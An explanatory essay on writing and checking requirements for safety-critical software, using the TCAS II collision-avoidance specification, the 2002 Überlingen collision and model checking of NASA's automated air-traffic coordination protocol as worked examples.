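# Specifying requirements for safety-critical systems, and why it can be harder than verifying the code

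## What a specification is and what a proof against it shows

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program, or a design for one, meets a written specification. Testing runs a program on some of its possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them, so engineers turn to proof where a single fault could kill people. The proof does not show whether the specification requires the right things.

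Engineers call checking a program against its specification verification, and checking the specification against what people need validation. Validation consists largely of asking those people. In NASA's software handbook, it includes confirming with stakeholders that the requirements are correct, complete, clear and consistent.

Most formal verification relies on proof assistants or model checkers. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks each step of a formal argument someone has written and rejects the argument if any step doesn't follow. With a model checker, an engineer instead supplies a property and a model of the design (the states the system can be in and the moves between them), and the tool searches every state for a violation. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of moves that led there.

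Both scale poorly. Donaldson (2026) explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, and that a proof can be several times as long as the program. Donaldson also found that the AI models of late 2025 write proofs well enough to make projects feasible that few teams would have attempted before. Nobody has to trust the AI, because an ordinary program checks the proofs. But this program checks only whether a proof establishes the given statement, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

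### Requirements, specifications and assumptions about the world

Specialists disagree about what the word "specification" means. When a group of them met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in September 2025 to discuss specifications, some took the word to mean a description of a program's expected behaviour, while others thought that nearly any software artefact qualified, including code. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that the group gave up on a definition and agreed to discuss the properties of specifications instead.

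"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, offers a stricter usage. It separates the machine (the computer system to be built) from the environment (the part of the world that the project is about). Zave later wrote that the environment is "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

A requirement is a statement of how people want the environment to be once the machine is running, for example that two aircraft never come too close. A domain assumption is a statement of how the environment is with or without the machine, such as that pilots respond to an instruction within a certain number of seconds. A specification is a statement of what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment, such as send a particular message when the radar reports two tracks converging. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based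 on the 1997 paper's definitions, distinguishes them by grammatical mood. Assumptions are indicative ("the door is shut"), while requirements and specifications are optative ("let the door be shut").

Programmers can build directly from a specification, but not from every requirement. Jackson and Zave, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), list the restrictions that make this possible. A specification refers only to things that the machine and the environment share, constrains only things that the machine controls, and can be followed without knowing the future. Air traffic software receives radar reports and sends messages, so its specification can refer only to those and not to the aeroplanes themselves.

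The requirement is about aeroplanes all the same, so some argument has to lead from the messages to the aeroplanes. Zave and Jackson's condition is

W, S ⊢ R

R is the set of requirements, S is the specification, and W is the set of domain assumptions. (W stands for "world"; the 1997 paper uses K, for "knowledge".) The comma means "together with", and ⊢ means that the statements on its right follow by proof from those on its left. So if the world is as W describes and the machine satisfies S, the requirements in R hold. A specification that meets this condition is sufficient.

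Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses a car handbrake that releases itself as its running example. The requirement is that the handbrake releases whenever the motor speeds up. The controller has no direct access to the motor or the brake; it reads a variable for motor speed and sets another for the brake. Its specification is that whenever the speed variable is "up", the brake variable is set to "off". W contains two assumptions: the speed variable is "up" exactly when the motor speeds up, and the brake releases exactly when its variable is "off". Replacing each variable's value in the specification with the physical event that W matches to it gives the requirement.

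That proof takes only two substitutions, and it is correct. But people want the brake to release when the driver wants to start, and motor speed is only a proxy for that intention. On a hot day, the air conditioner also speeds up the motor, so the brake releases even though the driver wants to stay still.

Zave and Jackson give five conditions for calling the work on requirements finished, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. Two of them require proofs, one that W and S together imply R and one that W and S do not contradict each other. The second proof is needed because anything follows from a contradiction, including R. Another condition restricts the form of S, as above. The other two require weaker evidence. Somebody must have validated that R expresses everything the customer wants and that each statement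 in W is true of the environment, and Zave and Jackson explain "validated" as "checked informally".

### Three meanings of "complete"

A specification may be called complete in any of three senses, and it can be complete in one but far from complete in another.

Input completeness means that the specification defines a response to every input in every state. Suppose a specification says that an alarm must sound when two aircraft are less than 5 miles apart and stay silent when they are more than 5 miles apart. It doesn't define what happens at exactly 5 miles. A tool can find this omission by checking whether any value satisfies none of the conditions, without any information about what the alarm is for. Researchers ran checks of this sort on the written requirements of TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of an impending collision.

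Sufficiency is Zave and Jackson's condition that W and S imply R. If people have written all three in a formal language, a machine can routinely check a proof of this too, once somebody supplies one. The machine may not be able to find the proof unaided because, as Donaldson points out, most of the interesting problems for software with unbounded data are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every case.

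The requirements, R, are complete if they contain everything people want. To check this, a machine would have to compare R with those wants, which are not a text. If somebody wrote them all down, the result would be a longer R, whose completeness would also need checking. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the user as the only "oracle" for the correctness of a specification, using the software-testing term for whatever supplies the right answer.

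Machines can help with this. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result have no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check then showed that a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy it. The specification should also have required that every element common to both lists appear in the result.

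The check uses examples of inputs with their correct outputs. It confirms that the specification accepts each correct output, then alters the output and measures how often the specification rejects the altered version. Because the examples reflect what somebody wanted, the check can find requirements missing from the specification, but only if the examples expose the omission.

Other checks need no examples. Rozier's *Specification* (2016) surveys several, called specification debugging. One tests whether any behaviour could satisfy the specification. Another detects clauses that make no difference to the outcome, such as a rule for a situation that never arises. A third tests whether some system could satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. These checks are good at finding specifications that nobody could have meant, but a specification can pass all of them and still leave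 out something important.

### An example: keeping aircraft apart

Take the requirement that no two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. Put formally, for any two aircraft at any moment:

horizontal distance ≥ 5 nautical miles, or difference in height ≥ 1,000 feet

The "and" has become an "or" because the requirement forbids two aircraft from being close both horizontally and vertically. Keeping the "and" would have forbidden two aircraft from cruising at the same height on opposite sides of a continent. Aircraft parked at neighbouring gates also break the rule, so the author restricts it to aircraft in flight.

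Software that grants or refuses permission to fly could have the specification "refuse every request". If W assumes that the sky is empty when the software starts, and that no aircraft takes off or enters the airspace without permission, then no aircraft is ever in flight. R holds because there is never a pair of aircraft in flight to break it. The empty sky plays the same role here as the empty list in Lahiri's example. The specification is also input-complete, since every request gets an answer. It therefore passes both of the tests that a machine can run, even though it grounds every flight.

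So the author adds a requirement that flights be allowed to land. The requirement needs a deadline, because otherwise landing a flight ten years later would satisfy it. Suppose the author chooses 15 minutes after the aircraft joins the queue for the runway. The separation rule doesn't imply that figure, so someone has to judge how long passengers should wait and how much fuel aircraft should carry.

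The two rules conflict when too many aircraft arrive. Suppose the aircraft fly in single file at one height before the final descent, at 140 knots (nautical miles an hour). With gaps of 5 nautical miles, 28 aircraft can pass each hour. If forty join the queue in an hour, at even intervals, the fortieth waits about 25 minutes, and no software can satisfy both rules. A tool that checks whether any system could meet the requirements can detect the conflict, but the author has to resolve it. The author can lengthen the deadline, send some flights to other airports, or hold them on the ground before departure, and each choice puts the delay on different people.

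The author can also take what looks like an easier way out and add to W the assumption that aircraft always join the queue at least 129 seconds apart. (Assuming no more than 28 an hour would not be enough, because all 28 might come at once.) The proof then succeeds again, but someone outside the software must make the assumption true. That may require a written procedure and people who follow it. Van Lamsweerde calls this kind of assumption an expectation, meaning one that prescribes how people or other parts of the world will behave and that the machine cannot enforce.

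Next, a pilot with a fire on board asks to land at once. If the aircraft enters the middle of a 5-mile gap between two others, it will be only 2.5 miles from each. The author must decide whether to relax the separation rule, and by how much, or to make the burning aircraft wait while the others turn aside. The author must also decide who may declare an emergency, whether the software accepts a pilot's declaration without checking it, and which aircraft goes first if two pilots declare at once. The exception also weakens the original rule. If aircraft must keep 5 miles apart "unless there is an emergency", and a fault leaves the emergency flag switched on, aircraft can fly any distance apart without breaking the rule.

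Each of these additions came from knowledge of flying, not from the formulas. Even with the emergency rule, there is no more indication in the text that it is complete than there was when all the flights were on the ground.

### Smith's argument: programs, models and the world

The separation example is mostly about gaps in R. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, was more worried about W, particularly what nobody had thought to include in it. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

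Smith argues that designers of a computer system begin with a model of the world, which has to leave out nearly everything to be usable. They write both the program and the specification in terms of this model, and a proof of correctness shows that the two agree. The proof does not address the relation between the model and the world, for which Smith says there was no theory at all. Yet the machine acts in the world, including the parts the model omits. If the designers did not think of the moon, neither the program nor the specification mentions it, and a proof that they agree will not reveal the omission. Simulation does not help either, because programmers build simulators from the same models. Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

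The paper also shows that a program can meet its specification without doing what was intended. Suppose a factoring program must, given a number C, produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program and proves that it complies, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the specification then rules out 1, the next version returns −1 and −14. Both programs meet their specifications, but neither is useful. Smith compares this to ordering a refrigerator by contract. The buyer can specify the temperature, volume and price, but is unlikely to think of adding that it must not fling projectiles when the door opens. Contracts between people work because common sense fills in what they omit, but a program has no common sense.

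In 1985, proofs covered programs of up to a few hundred lines, and Smith listed that limit among the obstacles. Proofs have since covered much larger programs, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, which has 8,700 lines of C. Larger proofs do not weaken the argument about models, because it does not depend on program size.

Zave and Jackson's scheme partly answers this, because engineers who follow it have to write W down. If someone at Thule had been required to write "whatever returns a strong radar echo from that direction is a missile", a colleague might have read the sentence and thought of the moon. Smith concedes a similar point, that trying to prove a program correct forces people to spell out their model and often reveals mistakes. But the proof from W goes through even if nobody thinks of the moon. Smith counts flight paths into airports among the more regular parts of the world,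 where modelling is most likely to work, and observes that even there people remain part of the system because unforeseeable things happen.

### Two meanings of "harder"

Rozier calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying aerospace systems, and others have said for decades that specifying a system is harder than proving that it meets the specification. That claim can mean two different things.

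Specifying a system can be harder than verifying it in the sense that it takes more labour. Rozier describes a study of an automated air traffic control design in which people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for a model checker, which then ran for less than 10 hours. A follow-up on a more complex version took over 1,000 hours of preparation and about 135 hours of computing, for 1,620 checks at about five minutes each. These figures compare human hours with machine hours, and the inputs include the model of the system as well as the properties to check, so they do not show how much labour specifying alone took.

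With proof assistants, though, the proof has tended to take more work than the specification. By Donaldson's figures, CompCert, a verified C compiler, has around 4,000 lines that define what programs in its various languages mean, and 32,000 lines of proof. Donaldson also quotes Anthony Hall's older view that the mathematics of specification is easy and any practising engineer should know it, but disagrees from experience. Both may be right, since Hall was talking about the notation, and the decisions in the aircraft example would be no easier in plain English. If AI now writes the 32,000 lines of proof, specification becomes a larger share of the remaining work without becoming any harder.

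Specifying requirements can also be harder than verifying code because there is no procedure for determining when the specification is finished. A proof may take years, and Donaldson remarks that the person writing it never knows how close the end is, but it is finished when the checker accepts it. Requirements have no equivalent check. Rozier asks how engineers can know when they are "done" extracting specifications, and classes the question as largely open. Nine years later, Chechik and colleagues still write that little is understood about what makes a specification correct. Careful reading is a weak substitute for a check. One participant in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of people who verify software for a living or for research, says that "specifications are harder to understand than the code".

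Specifying requirements can take a lot of labour, and it can be hard to know when they are complete, but either problem can occur without the other. Money, staff or better AI can reduce the labour, but it is much less clear that any of them would help an engineer know that no requirements are missing. For a real system, we therefore need to find out both where the hours went and how people decided that the requirements were complete.

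## TCAS II: writing the requirements for collision avoidance

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a computer on airliners that warns pilots when another aircraft is about to come too close, then advises them to climb or descend. It works without help from the ground, as a last defence in case controllers and pilots have both missed the danger. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993, and Europe since 2000. Engineers wrote its requirements in a formal language and ran automated checks on them, but a collision in 2002 exposed a weakness that the checks could not have found.

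### From radio replies to advisories

TCAS II relies on transponders, the radios with which aircraft report their altitude. The TCAS unit on one aircraft sends a query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The unit works out each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, its direction from the antenna, and its altitude from the contents of the reply. It then predicts when each aircraft will be closest to its own. Engineers call the time remaining until then tau, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a page about the 2002 collision published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing by a fifth of a nautical mile every second have a tau of 50 seconds.

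When tau falls below 48 seconds, the unit issues a traffic advisory. A synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft. If tau falls below 35 seconds and the predicted vertical separation is too small, the unit issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". These thresholds apply above 20,000 feet and come from the German accident bureau (BFU) report on the collision, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

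*Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) describes how a TCAS II unit selects a resolution advisory. The unit compares the vertical separation that climbing and descending would each produce, and picks the direction that gives more. It then chooses the gentlest manoeuvre that would still keep the aircraft safely apart, which may be only a limit on the rate of climb or descent, or a climb or descent at 1,500 feet a minute. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the units exchange messages so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". If the danger persists, the unit can raise the rate to 2,500 feet a minute or reverse the direction.

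TCAS II cannot move the aircraft's controls, so it can prevent a collision only if at least one pilot acts on its advice. Its designers assumed that the pilot would begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the advisory was to increase the rate of climb or descent. In Zave and Jackson's terms, this is a domain assumption.

Leveson and colleagues point out that no design could ensure that two aircraft never come too close, so they call this a goal rather than a requirement. "Minimise near-misses" can't be tested because nobody could tell when the number had reached its minimum, but "reduce near-misses" can. The goal also competes with constraints: TCAS II must not interfere with air traffic control, give pilots too many needless alarms, or take aircraft far from their assigned paths. No specification can be proved sufficient for a requirement that nobody can meet, so somebody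 has to judge how large a reduction in near-misses justifies the cost and the added risks.

### Recovering requirements from a design

From 1983 to 1992, a design document served as the requirements for TCAS II. It combined English with about 300 pages of pseudocode, which is program text written for people to read, and it went through six extensive revisions. The FAA found it hard to certify equipment without real requirements, so in 1990 a committee from industry and government began writing them in English. Meanwhile, Nancy Leveson, Mats Heimdahl, Holly Hildreth and Jon Reese, of the University of California, Irvine, began a formal version as an experiment. The committee adopted the formal version as the official specification and abandoned its own.

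The pseudocode was a poor statement of requirements because it described how one program computed its advice, down to the flags it set. It also didn't include reasons, so Leveson and colleagues often could not tell whether pilots needed a detail or it was just a result of how the program had been written. Nobody had kept a record of decisions during 15 years of development, and the people responsible for TCAS were trying to reconstruct them from memory and old memos.

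The new specification also had to match the units already in service, which the FAA had certified against the pseudocode. The Irvine team first built a simple model, then had to complicate it to reproduce what they regarded as errors and poor decisions in the pseudocode. Independent verifiers compared the two documents and reported many discrepancies, a large number of them peculiarities of the pseudocode.

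This comparison gave the team a definite test of whether they had finished, which people writing requirements rarely have. But it tested only agreement with an earlier design. If the pseudocode lacked a rule that pilots needed, a specification that matched it perfectly would lack the rule too.

### RSML and its tables

The team called its language RSML, for Requirements State Machine Language. An RSML specification consists of states and the transitions between them. In the TCAS II specification, one group of states describes the unit's own aircraft, and another describes each of up to 30 other aircraft. The unit classifies each aircraft it tracks as other traffic, proximate traffic, a potential threat or a threat. RSML lets an author nest states and run groups of them in parallel, so about 100 states, drawn on five pages, represent at least 10⁴⁰ combinations.

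The specification also describes the equipment around the computer, including how it can fail. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, may send a correct height while reporting a fault, or send nothing. It may also report no fault while sending a wrong height, which may be zero, the maximum, one repeated value or random numbers. Because these domain assumptions are written down, an altimeter specialist can dispute them.

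Every transition has a condition that determines when it happens. The team first wrote these conditions in predicate logic, a symbolic notation used in mathematics. The reviewers included pilots, airline representatives, manufacturers and FAA staff. Most were not computer scientists, and they told the team to find another notation. The team later discovered errors it had missed because the symbols were hard to read. A version that replaced parts of the formulas with English phrases looked simpler but was just as complicated.

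The team settled on the AND/OR table. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* include a formula for classing an aircraft as "other traffic", the least worrying class. With shortened names, it is

(lost ∧ ¬bearing) ∨ (lost ∧ ¬range) ∨ (lost ∧ bearing ∧ range ∧ ¬proximate ∧ ¬potential) ∨ ground

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The same condition as an AND/OR table is:

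| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft has stopped reporting altitude | T | T | T | · |
| Its bearing is valid | F | · | T | · |
| Its range is valid | · | F | T | · |
| It meets the test for proximate traffic | · | · | F | · |
| It meets the test for a potential threat | · | · | F | · |
| It is on the ground | · | · | · | T |

T means true, F means false, and a dot means the row doesn't matter in that column. A column is true if all its entries match the facts (the AND), and the condition is true if at least one column is true (the OR). The leftmost column applies to an aircraft that has stopped reporting its altitude and whose bearing is not valid. A pilot who doesn't know logical notation can read that column and ask whether it is wise to stop treating such an aircraft as a threat.

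After a ten-minute tutorial, the reviewers quickly found errors in the team's first version. The dots helped, because an expert who has to accept that a row "doesn't matter" may realise that it does. This evidence comes from the team's own experience, without a controlled comparison. Leveson and colleagues say it gives some support to the hypothesis that people find more errors in a notation close to the way they already think, but that experiments still have to test it.

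The reviewers' needs also affected what the diagrams meant. RSML grew out of Statecharts, an earlier notation for state machines. In Statecharts, an input can trigger a transition whose output triggers another, and this later transition can displace one that the original input should obviously have triggered. A reviewer who followed the arrows would expect the wrong behaviour. RSML therefore completes every transition that the input triggers before it starts any that their outputs trigger. As a result, an RSML machine can loop forever, whereas a Statecharts step always ends, but the team preferred that risk to misleading its reviewers.

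### Checking for gaps and overlaps

Reviewers find the errors they think to look for. In work published in 1996, Heimdahl and Leveson automated two checks on the conditions for leaving a state. The checks test for input completeness, which here means that at least one condition holds in every case, and consistency, which means that no two ever hold at once. If two do, two manufacturers could follow the specification faithfully and build units that give different advice.

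Suppose a much simplified unit chooses between "climb" and "descend" based on whether climbing would give more separation than descending and whether the aircraft is too low to descend. In the first draft of the requirements, the unit advises a climb if climbing gives more separation. It advises a descent if climbing does not give more separation and the aircraft is not too low.

| Climbing gives more separation | Too low to descend | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
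|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | climb | climb | climb |
| T | T | climb | climb | climb |
| F | F | descend | descend | descend |
| F | T | no advice | climb and descend | climb |

The first draft fails the completeness check because it has no rule for an aircraft that would do better to descend but is too low. The author adds a rule to climb whenever the aircraft is too low. Thinking this rule is enough to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, the author also deletes the height condition from the rule for descending. Both rules now apply to the low aircraft, so the second draft fails the consistency check. The author restores the height condition in the third draft, which passes both checks.

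The third draft is still wrong for an aircraft that cannot climb fast enough, for example because the crew has set it up for landing. The real TCAS II has rules against giving climb advice in such cases. Neither check would reveal that this table lacks those rules, because no row mentions the aircraft's ability to climb.

With two facts, a person can list all four cases, but each further fact doubles the number, and 30 facts give more than a billion. A tool can avoid listing them by treating the conditions as formulas. It tests consistency by checking whether "A and B" can ever be true, and completeness by checking whether "A or B" is always true. Heimdahl and Leveson ran such tests directly on the TCAS II conditions, a few at a time, so they did not have to search the 10⁴⁰ combinations of states.

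The checks found real gaps and overlaps in the TCAS II requirements, but they also raised false alarms because the analysis treated each comparison as a separate statement and ignored the arithmetic inside it. For example, if one transition requires x − y > 1200 and another requires x ≤ 1200 + y, the two conditions can never hold together, because each is the opposite of the other. The analysis would treat them as unrelated and report an overlap. An engineer has to examine each report by hand, and if most of them are false, the real errors become easy to miss.

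Newer tools can do the arithmetic. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* (Menghi, Balai and colleagues, 2024) describes using an SMT solver to check tables written in Simulink, a widely used engineering package. An SMT solver handles arithmetic as well as logic, so it can detect that the two comparisons exclude each other.

### Questions to ask of any control system

The idea of checking requirements for general kinds of omission predates these tools. In *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991) define criteria for finding errors in specifications. The criteria concern behaviour observable from outside the computer and focus on ambiguity and robustness, meaning the software's ability to cope when its environment doesn't behave as expected.

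Several of them are questions an engineer can ask about any control system. The first item in the *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, which Lutz translated into plain English, is whether the software's response to out-of-range values is specified for every input. RSML has a place for the answer in the definition of each variable, where an author might write that the software treats such values as zero. That could be dangerous for a height above the ground, so someone who knows aircraft has to choose the response.

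The checklist also covers inputs that never arrive. The requirements must state how long the software waits for an input and when that wait begins. For TCAS II, this means deciding how long the unit should keep predicting the path of an aircraft whose transponder has stopped replying.

The University of Washington's *Where may formulae come from?* gives a further criterion, that the specification should cover behaviour before startup, after shutdown and while the computer is off-line. If a TCAS unit restarts in flight, other aircraft may already be close, and the unit has no record of their earlier movements to show whether they are climbing.

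These questions reveal more than the completeness check because they cover facts that the author may have left out of the tables. But they come from experience with control systems in general, so they can only show where a requirement may be missing, and the author still has to supply it.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, on the German shore of Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Tupolev carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich, and both had working TCAS II units running version 7 of the software.

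One controller in Zurich was working at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar system into a reduced mode that gave no visual warning of conflicts. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

At 21:34:42 universal time, when the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart, both crews received traffic advisories. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At 21:34:56, just after the message ended, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed the advisory at once. According to the BFU, the Tupolev's copilot said that TCAS was advising a climb, and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated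 the instruction, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet.

The controller did not know about the advisories. No automatic link sent them to the ground, and the Boeing's crew could not report theirs for 23 seconds because the radio channel was busy. The controller then missed the report, part of which overlapped with a call from a third aircraft. International rules required controllers to stop redirecting an aircraft once its pilot had reported an advisory, so the rules gave no protection until then.

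Pilots had conflicting rules about which instruction to obey. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) stated in an attachment to a technical volume that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but its operating procedures left them free to use their "best judgement". The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicts with a controller's clearance. The Tupolev's own manual ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Elsewhere, it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The BFU counted these contradictions among the systemic causes of the accident.

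TCAS II therefore depended on what van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, an assumption that people have to make true. The rules should have made pilots follow the advisories, but they had the same kind of fault as the second draft in the table above. When the controller said "descend" and TCAS advised "climb", one rule supported descending, another supported climbing, and both applied. A consistency check would have found this overlap if somebody had written the pilots' rules as a table. Heimdahl and Leveson's checks covered the conditions in the TCAS specification, but the conflict was in manuals for people.

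Even if the overlap had been found, someone would still have had to decide which rule took priority. The BFU argued that pilots should follow TCAS, because it issues an advisory only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed and no time remains for discussion. The units on the two aircraft also coordinate their advisories, so a pilot who goes against one may climb or descend together with the other aircraft. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories whatever the controller says.

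### Why the advisory did not reverse

TCAS II might still have prevented the collision by reversing both advisories. A "climb" for the Boeing and a "descend" for the Tupolev would have agreed with what the Tupolev's crew was already doing. Version 7 could issue such a reversal, but the BFU lists several conditions:

- at least 9 seconds had passed since the original advisory, and at least 4 remained before the predicted collision;
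- the new directions promised more vertical separation than the old ones, and more than 100 feet;
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The designers included such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, because pilots who hear "climb", then "descend", then "climb" again will stop trusting the system.

At Überlingen, the two aircraft descended almost together. The Tupolev's TCAS computer stored heights in steps of 128 feet, and in those figures the Tupolev was either level with the Boeing or one step below it throughout the descent. That was the right order for a reversal, but the gap was too small, at less than 100 feet eight seconds before the collision. The TCAS units kept their advisories in the original directions and strengthened them. When the Boeing's crew obeyed the advisory to descend faster, the gap shrank further.

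The completeness and consistency checks cannot detect this fault, because the reversal rule gives exactly one answer in every situation, to reverse or not. That answer was wrong for two aircraft descending side by side, so the failure was one of sufficiency. The case never arises as long as W includes the assumption that both pilots follow their advisories. To find the fault, somebody must remove that assumption and work out what happens when one pilot does the opposite of what the advisory says.

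Leveson and colleagues had written in 1992 that the pilot might not follow an advisory. The checklist's question about missing inputs also extends naturally to outputs, such as what the software should do if it advises a climb and the altimeter shows a descent. Engineers working with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had identified the weakness in the reversal logic before the accident, and a proposal to change it, CP112, already existed. Eurocontrol later concluded that the change would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed advisory and the Tupolev had continued to descend.

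The change became part of version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008. From December 2015, the European Union required version 7.1 on airliners already in service. This version monitors whether the aircraft is moving as the advisory requires. If two equipped aircraft are both climbing or both descending because one crew is not following its advisory, the system can reverse the advisory for the complying crew and change the other crew's advisory to match what their aircraft is already doing. It can do this even when the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart.

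Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old phrase always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots had responded by climbing or descending faster. The software had selected the correct manoeuvre in those cases, so no analysis of its tables would have revealed the problem.

The new reversal logic no longer depends on both crews complying, but it still depends on one crew following the reversed advisory and the other either doing the same or carrying on as before. Under the new logic, if the Tupolev's crew had decided to obey the original "climb" just as the Boeing's advisory reversed, both aircraft would have started to climb.

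## Automated separation and ACAS X: proving that requirements are sufficient

At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had instructions from two sources and no clear rule about which to obey. NASA has since worked on an air traffic system, the Automated Airspace Concept, in which a pilot could receive instructions from three sources. It keeps TCAS and the human controller, and adds two ground-based programs. AutoResolver looks for conflicts 3 to 20 minutes ahead and proposes solutions, which a controller sends to the pilots. TSAFE, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment, handles conflicts less than 3 minutes ahead and can send instructions directly to aircraft.

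The design assigns control according to how soon two aircraft would come too close. Between 3 minutes and 1 minute before that point, the controller can hand the conflict to TSAFE, resolve it personally, or wait. Below 1 minute, TSAFE automatically takes control of the aircraft and returns them to the controller afterwards. Below 30 seconds, TCAS advises the pilots directly. Pilots must give TCAS priority over TSAFE, and TSAFE priority over the controller, which avoids the kind of overlap that the BFU found in the pilots' manuals.

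### Model-checking the protocol

NASA's engineers had tested the programs separately, assuming that the whole system would work if each program did. Zhao and Rozier (2012), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, examined how the programs work together. They interviewed the system's architects and modelled the protocol for three aircraft in the model checker NuSMV. The model has 97 true-or-false variables for such things as whether a conflict exists, who has sent an instruction and whether the pilot has carried it out, but it contains no flight paths.

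The domain assumptions are generous: at least one of the three programs detects every conflict, every instruction resolves its conflict if the pilot follows it, controllers and pilots make no mistakes, and no message gets lost. Any failure that remains must therefore come from the protocol.

Zhao and Rozier wrote most of the requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment". The requirement that every TSAFE alert eventually ends is

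G (alert → F no alert)

Seven entries in their list of formulas restate sentences from NASA's description of the design, and they used these to check the model. If the model violated one, either the model or the formula misrepresented the design, and a person had to work out which. The other five came from conversations with the designers and express what the system must achieve.

Two of those five failed. One required that once TSAFE has control of an aircraft, the aircraft no longer carries out the controller's instructions. NuSMV found a sequence that breaks this rule. TSAFE detects an urgent conflict between aircraft 1 and 3, and selects only aircraft 3 to move. Just before TSAFE takes control, the controller sends an instruction to aircraft 1. TSAFE sends aircraft 1 nothing, because it doesn't need to move, so its pilot obeys the priority rule by following the controller, possibly into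 the new path of aircraft 3. The designers then had TSAFE send "hold current route" to any aircraft in the conflict that it is not moving.

The other failure begins when TSAFE instructs aircraft 1 to manoeuvre and a TCAS advisory interrupts. TSAFE makes a new plan that moves aircraft 2 and 3 instead, but aircraft 1 receives no message that its earlier instruction has expired. After the TCAS manoeuvre, the pilot carries out the old instruction. The designers added a message to cancel the old instruction.

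Checking everything took more than nine hours, which is slow for designers who want to try out changes. Zhao and Rozier therefore built a second, looser model in which the aircraft variables change at random. This model allows every behavior of the full model and more, so any temporal-logic requirement that holds in it also holds in the full model. Checking it took about half an hour, and only the requirements that failed there needed the longer check.

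### Testing a formula before using it

A formula can pass a model checker for the wrong reason, and the specification-debugging checks that Rozier surveys can reveal this. Take a simple requirement for software that gives aircraft permission to land:

G (request → F grant)

Whenever a pilot requests permission, the software grants it, either then or later.

The satisfiability test checks whether any behaviour could make the formula true. The landing formula passes, because the software could grant every request immediately. Rozier also tests the formula's negation, which here means that the software leaves some request ungranted forever. If no behaviour could make the negation true, every system would meet the requirement, so proving that a particular system meets it would show nothing about that system. Rozier then tests all the requirements together. The landing formula, "a pilot makes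 at least one request" and "the software never grants anything" are each satisfiable, but no behaviour satisfies all three.

An ordinary model checker can run these tests. The engineer supplies a model that permits every possible behaviour and asks the tool to prove that the formula is always false. If the formula is satisfiable, the proof fails and the tool prints a behaviour that makes the formula true.

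Zhao and Rozier caught an error of their own this way. Their requirement that every TSAFE alert eventually ends has the same form as the landing formula, with the alert as the request and its end as the grant. To keep NuSMV from considering unrealistic behaviours in which nothing ever progresses, they had added a fairness constraint, an assumption that some event keeps happening forever, and chose "there is no alert" as the event. But if the system keeps returning to a state without alerts, every alert ends, whatever TSAFE does. In Zave and Jackson's terms, W alone implied R.

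The formula had passed the satisfiability tests on its own, and the error appeared only when Zhao and Rozier tested it together with the constraint. They replaced the constraint with a weaker one, that no alert remains permanently more than a minute away from a loss of separation, and the requirement still held in the full model.

Vacuity is a different problem because it depends on the design. If a mistake in the model prevents pilots from ever making a request, the landing formula holds because there is nothing to grant, just as the separation rule held when no aircraft could take off. A vacuity check can reveal this by altering part of the formula. For example, replacing "F grant" with "false" makes the formula require that no request ever occurs. If the design satisfies this version too, it passed the original without having to grant anything.

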